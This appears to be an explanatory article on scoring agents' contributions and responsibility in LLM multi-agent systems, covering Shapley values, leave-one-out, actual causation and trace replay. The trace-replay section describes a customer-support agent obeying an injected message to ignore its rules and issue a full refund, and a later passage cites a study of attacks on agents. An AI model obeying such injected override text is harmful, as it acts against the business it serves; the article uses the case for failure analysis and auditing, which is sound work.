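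In Liu's scores, the average interaction between planning and memory is 0.018 over all 32 combinations, but 0.067 over the 16 combinations with an odd number of parts. The second estimate is higher because it also includes the interaction of tools, structured reasoning and reflection. The average effect of tools hardly changes, from 0.162 to 0.158, so half the runs are enough to find a dominant part.

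### Combinations that cannot run

An agent still runs without a planning prompt, but a team often can't run without its orchestrator, the agent that assigns the subtasks and writes the final answer. With one orchestrator and five workers, 32 of the 64 possible combinations of agents lack the orchestrator, and the experimenter must decide what value to give them.

The simplest choice is to assign a value of zero to any combination of agents that cannot run. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a team of seven agents that trades shares. Three agents analyse the market, three turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader decides. A combination can run only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. Only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 combinations qualify, so the method needs far fewer model calls.

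The zeros also affect the scores. Suppose every combination that can run earns 1, so that no agent's skill makes a difference. In a random order of arrival, the trader completes a working team if at least one analyst and one outlook agent have already arrived. The probability of this is 9/14, which is therefore the trader's Shapley value. Each of the other six agents gets 5/84, less than a tenth as much. HiveMind rewrites the instructions of the agent with the lowest score, so a mediocre trader in a profitable team could avoid a rewrite simply because nothing runs without it.

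Another option is to replace a part instead of removing it. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Each module runs on either a small default model or the model under test, so all 16 combinations work. For conversations between agents, the training proposal by Yang and colleagues replays the original exchange up to an absent agent's first turn, then gives that agent a default output. Both methods avoid artificial zeros, but they measure how much better a part is than its substitute, not how much the system would lose if nothing filled that role.

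### Four ways to change an agent

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared several such choices on the same teams. Their four benchmarks cover crafting items in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research in a collection of documents, and programming. Each team had four or five specialized workers running on GPT-5.4. The workers operated independently, exchanged findings with one another, reported to an orchestrator, or did both of the last two. For each agent, the researchers tried four interventions:

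- removing it
- asking a language model to predict the result of removing it
- replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model
- giving it automatically improved instructions

The scores depended heavily on the intervention. In Shapley-style averages, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points. Replacing its model generally changed the rate by between −4 and +3 points. The system therefore needed an orchestrator, but no particular model was essential to the role. In the programming team, only one worker could write code. In the two structures without an orchestrator, removing this worker lowered the success rate by more than 60 points, while improving its instructions raised the rate by only 2 or 3 points.

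It therefore helps to measure the effect of the change one intends to make. HiveMind uses removal scores to decide which agent's instructions to rewrite. Rewriting the instructions of the one agent chosen this way gave a success rate of 44.2 percent, averaged over benchmarks and team structures. Choosing the agent by the leave-one-out effect of new instructions gave 48.0 percent, and calculating those scores took 12 percent fewer tokens.

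### Imagining an agent's absence

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that rerunning altered systems takes a lot of computation and gives unstable results. For teams that debate a question, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed a substitute that needs less computation in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*. After the debate, each agent answers once more while disregarding another named agent. In tests with older models, they compared this method with running a new debate without a strong agent, and the team's accuracy moved in the same direction under both methods in six of nine settings.

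Lu and colleagues tested a related method, in which an outside language model judges whether a team would still succeed without certain agents. They compared these predictions with real runs of every combination of agents. In 50 of 64 comparisons, covering four judges, four benchmarks and four team structures, the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average success rate. In the crafting game, the judges were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and neither a detailed rubric nor a vote over repeated judgments consistently helped.

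The judges predicted well when the answer was obvious. For independent programmers, their predictions explained 79 to 96 percent of the variance, because any team without the one worker who writes code must fail. They often ranked combinations roughly correctly but overestimated all of them. A developer could use such predictions to decide which agents to test first, but not to estimate how much removing an agent would reduce performance.

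### When leave-one-out is enough

Scoring a team of six agents takes 7 runs per task with leave-one-out and 63 with Shapley values. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley values. Its rankings agreed fairly well with Shapley rankings, with average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the intervention.

The researchers then changed agents one after another in the order of each ranking and averaged the success rate over all the steps. Leave-one-out rankings did only 0.4 percentage points worse than Shapley rankings, where a typical average was 38 percent. The gap looks a little smaller than it is because all rankings give the same result before the first change and after the last, but the extra runs needed for Shapley rankings still improved the result very little.

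An orchestrator helps to explain the agreement. If nothing works without it, a worker adds nothing until the orchestrator has joined, so the Shapley value gives most weight to cases where the worker joins late. With five workers, the case where a worker joins the orchestrator and the other four gets five times the weight of the case where it joins the orchestrator alone. Leave-one-out uses only the case where the worker joins last. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

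Duplicates had the opposite effect. The office team had two identical agents for customer records and email, and adding the second when all the other agents were present gained nothing. Most agents on that team had leave-one-out scores near zero. Without an orchestrator, the correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was only 0.50 for independent workers and 0.10 for workers that shared findings. Removing one agent from the office team raised its success rate by 3.5 points and cut its token use by 26.5 percent, but removing more made the team worse. Developers can therefore start with leave-one-out scores, as long as they recalculate the scores after each removal.

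All these scores are averages over many tasks, so they don't identify the agent responsible for one particular failure.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

The scores also depend on which outcome the experimenter measures. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a system in which language-model agents act as a medical team. One agent assigns the patient to specialists, the specialists discuss the case over several rounds, a lead physician summarizes, and reviewers check the result. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini. The researchers replaced the model behind one agent at a time with Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, and measured the effect on 100 diagnosis questions and 200 questions about medical ethics.

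The ranking of the agents nearly reversed between diagnostic accuracy and the ethics score. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little reason to replace the specialists' model or to keep the safety reviewer's.

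Lu and colleagues then replaced the model behind three roles that seemed to lower the ethics score while adding little to accuracy: the specialists, the agent that assigns patients, and a reviewer that records the doctors' reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points and diagnostic accuracy held steady, so the problem was the model in those roles rather than the roles themselves. Removing three agents chosen by their removal scores lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points and slightly reduced accuracy.

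The three replacements together gained less than the 6 points from replacing the specialists' model alone, so their effects were not additive. But one point of accuracy is only one question, and 4 points on the ethics test are about eight answers, so a developer should repeat the audit with more questions before relying on the exact ranking.

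## Finding who or what caused a harmful outcome

After a harmful outcome, an investigator has to explain one particular run. Someone who asks who caused the harm may want to know who took part in producing it, whose removal would have prevented it, or who should answer for it. One set of additive scores can't serve all three purposes.

### A false invoice

Suppose a company uses three AI agents to handle invoices. Agents B and C each read a separate mailbox and forward the invoices they find, and agent A pays whatever reaches it. A fraudster sends the same false invoice to both mailboxes. Both agents forward it, and A pays it once. The company loses the money if A and at least one of B and C act, so $v(S)$ is 1 for any coalition that contains A and at least one other agent, and 0 for the rest.

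This is the glove game in another form, so the Shapley values are again 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, and the leave-one-out scores are 1, 0 and 0. Removing both B and C would prevent the entire loss, because A would have nothing to pay. Adding their Shapley values gives an estimate of only a third of the loss, and adding their leave-one-out scores gives an estimate of zero.

B and C have a Shapley interaction score of −1/2, the average of their discrete derivatives when A is absent (0) and when A is present (1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1). The negative score is a sign of redundancy between B and C, but it doesn't prove that they can fully replace each other, because a partial redundancy that held with or without A could also give −1/2.

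To find out who took part, the investigator needs more than the value function $v$. Suppose the log records that A opened B's copy first, paid it, and discarded C's copy as a duplicate. C's copy played no part in the payment. Yet $v$ would be the same if A had opened C's copy first, because it contains only the outcome for each group of agents, so no score calculated from $v$ alone, additive or not, can separate B from C.

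Responsibility for the loss depends on duties as well as causes. If the company told A to pay every forwarded invoice, and told B and C to check each sender, then A did its job and the other two didn't, even though A has the highest score. Responsibility may also lie with someone outside the list of agents, such as the manager who decided that payments needed no human approval.

### Sufficient sets and preventing sets

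For prevention, listing sets of agents works better than scoring agents individually. The minimal sets sufficient for the loss are {A, B} and {A, C}, and the minimal sets whose removal prevents it are {A} and {B, C}. Each list determines the other, because removing a set of agents prevents the loss exactly when that set includes at least one member of every sufficient set. If adding an agent never prevents the loss, either list also determines which coalitions produce it, but the three Shapley values don't.

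Under the same condition, finding one minimal preventing set takes only one test per agent. The investigator removes every agent, then restores them one at a time, removing again any agent whose return brings back the harm. Restoring A, then B, then C gives {B, C}, because A causes no harm alone but does with either B or C. Restoring A last gives {A}. To find a minimal sufficient set, the investigator starts with every agent present and removes them one at a time, restoring any agent whose removal stops the harm.

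The lists of minimal sufficient sets can become very long. If harm occurs whenever any 10 of 20 agents act, there are 184,756 such sets, so it is better to state the rule than to list them. The condition can also fail when adding an agent prevents the harm. For example, a fourth agent that sometimes detects fraud may stop the loss, so the investigator has to state whether it was present in each test.

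### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

A common starting point in law and philosophy is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If two agents each do enough to cause a harm, neither action passes the test, because the other would have caused the harm anyway. The harm then seems to have no cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain it using a causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

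- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Under some contingency, meaning a hypothetical setting of other variables, the outcome depends on the event. As long as the event still happens, the outcome must also occur under this contingency, even if variables on the path between them return to their actual values.
- The event includes nothing superfluous.

B's forwarding of the invoice is an actual cause of the loss because, under the contingency that C doesn't forward it, the company loses money if and only if B forwards it.

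Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility, $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation needed to make the outcome depend on the event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. A needs no changes, so $k = 0$ and its degree is 1. B and C each need one change, so each has degree 1/2.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
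| Leave-one-out score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Degrees of responsibility needn't sum to 1, because they aren't shares of a total. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, each supporter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that supporter's vote could decide the result.

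Unlike Shapley values, the degrees distinguish two agents who both had to act (1 each) from two agents when either alone was enough (1/2 each). But they aren't enough to determine which agents to remove together to prevent a harm. Suppose a harm requires A or B, and also C or D, and all four act. Each agent has a degree of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/4. Removing A and B prevents the harm. If the harm instead requires A or C, and also B or D, the degrees and Shapley values stay the same, but removing A and B no longer prevents it.

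*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the definition with legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. B passes, because {A, B} suffices for the loss and A alone doesn't. An auditor who has listed the minimal sufficient sets can therefore apply this test directly.

### Objections to the definition

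Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which variables the analyst includes in the model. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model contains only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also contains whose rock hit, Billy's throw isn't a cause. Suzy's degree is then 1 if the analyst allows a contingency in which Billy throws but misses, and 1/2 if not.

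Likewise, in a model of the invoice case that includes which copy A opened, C's forwarding is no longer a cause. Such a model has an advantage over $v$ because it can use evidence from the log. But two auditors with different models can reach different conclusions about the same run, and neither can check the other's conclusion unless both publish their models.

The degree also falls as redundant participants join. After a 1001–0 vote, each supporter's degree is 1/501. Chockler and Halpern see a use for this in engineering, because a component with a low degree has backups. The degree is much less suitable for measuring accountability, because a company could reduce everyone's responsibility by adding agents that do the same harmful thing.

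Responsibility in this sense ignores what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, the agent's expected degree of responsibility given its beliefs before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and no shooter knows which, the person holding that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if B was sure that C would forward the invoice but saw only a 10 percent chance that A would pay it, B's degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. A court might instead ask what B should have believed. Neither measure includes intentions or available alternatives, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

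### Agents that react to one another

Agents usually act in sequence, and what one does depends on what others have done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies causation in this setting, where each agent sees only part of the situation. It starts from a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, in which a contingency can only hold other variables at their actual values. Under this version, the causes in the simple invoice model are the minimal preventing sets: A alone, and B and C together.

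Even this version can give strange answers when agents react to each other. In one story, an assassin will poison a victim's coffee only after seeing someone add an antidote. A bodyguard adds the antidote, the assassin adds the poison, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have used the poison. Rerunning the story without the bodyguard avoids this mistake because the assassin can then react.

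Halpern also reviews a repair that considers how normal a contingency is. Poison without an antidote would be abnormal for this assassin. Triantafyllou and colleagues found other cases where considering normality isn't enough, and proposed a definition that uses the information each agent had when it chose an action.

One study compared definitions of actual cause on Goofspiel, a card game, with up to 12 actions per game. Most games had at least 13 actual causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition, which makes a list of causes hard to act on. In most games, at least two of the actions violated the study's requirement about the circumstances in which agents choose. Correcting for this and for causes with superfluous parts changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method.

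Triantafyllou and colleagues also require that an agent can't lower its degree of responsibility by repeating a harmful command. Under the original formula, if an agent sends the same command three times and any one would have been enough, each command has a degree of 1/3, so repetition seems to reduce responsibility. A follow-up paper, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), uses a tree search to find actual causes with less computation.

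When outcomes depend on chance, reruns can't establish whether a different action would have prevented a particular failure, because they measure only how often each outcome occurs. If an alternative action would have succeeded 70 percent of the time, different causal models can agree on that rate but disagree about whether the action would have succeeded in the run that failed.

### Finding the decisive step by reading

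Many developers ask a language model to read the record of a failed run, called a trace, and name the step that went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well this works on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each trace, experts labelled the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best early methods identified the exact step at fault only about 14 percent of the time. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 52.7 percent for the exact step and 72.3 percent for the agent. It has a language model map how each step used earlier ones, then follow possible errors through the map.

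Newer models also do much better without such help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested direct prompting, and GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4 percent of the steps in the shorter, automatically generated traces. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer, hand-crafted traces, with 39.3 percent, or 11 of 28.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with known causes instead of relying on experts to judge what went wrong. It replays a successful run up to some step and then injects an error, and has produced 12,326 failed runs this way. On 300 of them, Deng and colleagues identified the exact step 80.3 percent of the time. But a single prompt to the same model identified it 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent on the original benchmark, so injected errors seem to be much easier to spot than natural ones.

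Better accuracy on these benchmarks wouldn't solve the problem of joint causes. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that several steps can meet the definition of a decisive error, and that only the earliest then counts. If a failure needed two errors, correcting either would have saved the run, but a model that names the later one gets no credit. If either of two independent errors was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither meets the definition. In their training proposal, Yang and colleagues also look for the first error when a run fails, and use Shapley values only to share credit for success.

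### Rerunning a trace from a chosen step

Since June 2026, investigators have been able to rerun a trace with Shah's software. To test a step, the software keeps all earlier steps as recorded, lets the agent choose again at that step, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times. The step's effect is how much this lowers the share of runs that end badly.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so the decision is the step to fix.

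When the agent chooses again at an early step, it also chooses again at every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is the last point where choosing again could still rescue the run.

That rule selects one step, but some runs end badly only if two steps both go wrong. If the investigator reruns each step in turn while keeping the other wrong, each looks fully responsible, and their effects sum to about 2. If the investigator reruns the other step as well, it will usually go right anyway, so each looks irrelevant and the effects sum to about 0.

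These totals assume that the errors rarely recur. In Shah's test, the reported total effect of $1 - q^2 = 0.91$ implies that each step goes wrong with probability $q = 0.3$ when the agent chooses again. Each step's effect is then 0.70 if the other step is held wrong and 0.21 if the agent chooses the other step again, so the two steps' effects sum to 1.4 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. The Shapley value averages the two effects and gives each step 0.455. The software recovered the correct split, with estimates of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Its total of 0.909 is weaker evidence, because a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct split.

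Shah writes that the Shapley value "resolves" the case of joint failure. It does resolve the double counting. To test whether it also identifies what to fix, compare this failure with one where either error is enough and each recurs about 4.6 percent of the time:

| | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes with both steps open | 9% | 9% |
| Bad outcomes with one step held wrong | 30% | 100% |
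| Bad outcomes with both steps held wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Fall in bad outcomes from rerunning one step only | 70 points | 0 points |

As with the AND and OR games, the Shapley values don't distinguish the two failures, but the interaction between the steps is 0.49 in one and −0.91 in the other. Reporting the interaction requires no extra runs, because it uses the same outcomes as the Shapley values.

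The software has so far passed tests only on synthetic examples with known causes. It also can't safely rerun real tools with side effects, such as one that sends the refund.

### Scoring a trace without rerunning it

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, from July 2026, uses no reruns. A language model breaks the trace into pieces of content, then links each scored item in the final answer to the pieces that support it and the agents that supplied them. For each item, the method lists the smallest groups of agents that provide enough support and calculates Shapley values from these groups.

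In an illustrative medical case, agents A and B reach a diagnosis together in two steps, while C reaches it directly from the patient's record. The smallest groups that can reach the diagnosis are therefore {A, B} and {C}. If 10 points are divided among the agents for the diagnosis, C gets 6.67 and A and B get 1.67 each. The list of groups is more useful to an auditor than the scores because it shows that C could replace A and B.

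The main test used 50 medical questions, with three agents working independently. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out scores, and needed one-seventh as many model calls as the exact calculation. This setting was favourable because the agents couldn't affect one another.

Some of the method's errors would matter in an investigation. In one case, A and B both recognized a skin infection, but the method credited only A, even though B's answer was enough on its own. In another, all three agents failed to advise clearly against a treatment with little evidence behind it. The method assigned the whole penalty to B, which had hedged, when each agent should have received a third. Many harms are omissions of this kind. A trace also doesn't show what an agent would have done if another had failed, so reading it can't reveal an unused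 backup.

The researchers also compared the scores with the damage from corrupting or removing each agent in four workflows of five agents each. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for moderate or strong corruption and 0.81 for removal. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each workflow included an agent that only passed text along and therefore scored close to zero on every measure.

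An agent's contribution sometimes differed sharply from the impact of its failure. In the medical workflow, the agent that chose the next action had 22 percent of the total contribution but accounted for 78 percent of the damage from removing agents. In another workflow, specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. This final agent had a very low contribution score, yet corrupting it could make the system's score collapse. An auditor can largely ignore such an agent when tracing who supplied the content, but should check it early when trying to prevent the next failure. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people may mistake contribution scores for definitive measures of responsibility.

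### What an audit report should state

An audit report should start by defining the value function $v$, including which outcome counts as harm, how the auditor measured it, whether the results describe one run or an average over many, and what it means for a contributor to be absent. For the invoices, $v$ could be the loss from this one fraud or the average loss over a year of payments, and the agents might rank differently under each.

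The report should also describe the intervention, which should match the decision that follows. Removing A, replacing its model and telling it to check senders are different changes. In the medical team, replacing models and removing agents moved the ethics score in opposite directions.

An auditor who only read traces should say so in the report, because patterns in traces can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of attacks on AI agents. The harmful content arrived in a response from a service in 84.9 percent of the successful attacks they could classify, but 84.6 percent of the tasks delivered it that way, so the high share is not evidence that agents handle such responses poorly. After adjustment, they found no clear difference between services and local files.

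Additive scores should come with their fit error. For the invoices, the best additive rule explains 73 percent of the variance over the eight coalitions, but it predicts that removing B and C would halve the loss, when removing them would prevent it entirely. The auditor should therefore report the error for each removal that somebody might carry out, as well as the average error.

Joint removals need a separate list of the groups the auditor tested, the results, and the groups left untested. Six agents form 15 pairs, so testing every pair is often feasible. Without such tests, a leave-one-out score of zero is not evidence that an agent was uninvolved. The same applies to a network component with a backup, or to one of several documents that taught a model the same false claim.

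Finally, the report should state the uncertainty. If 20 reruns without B and C produce no loss, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Estimating joint effects takes even more runs.

Reruns can also agree with one another but fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of an agent task in which tools failed at random, then continued from identical copies of each state. The continuations from each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grades were the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

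Auditors should compare unaltered reruns with the original run and report how often they agree. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of this rate for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.
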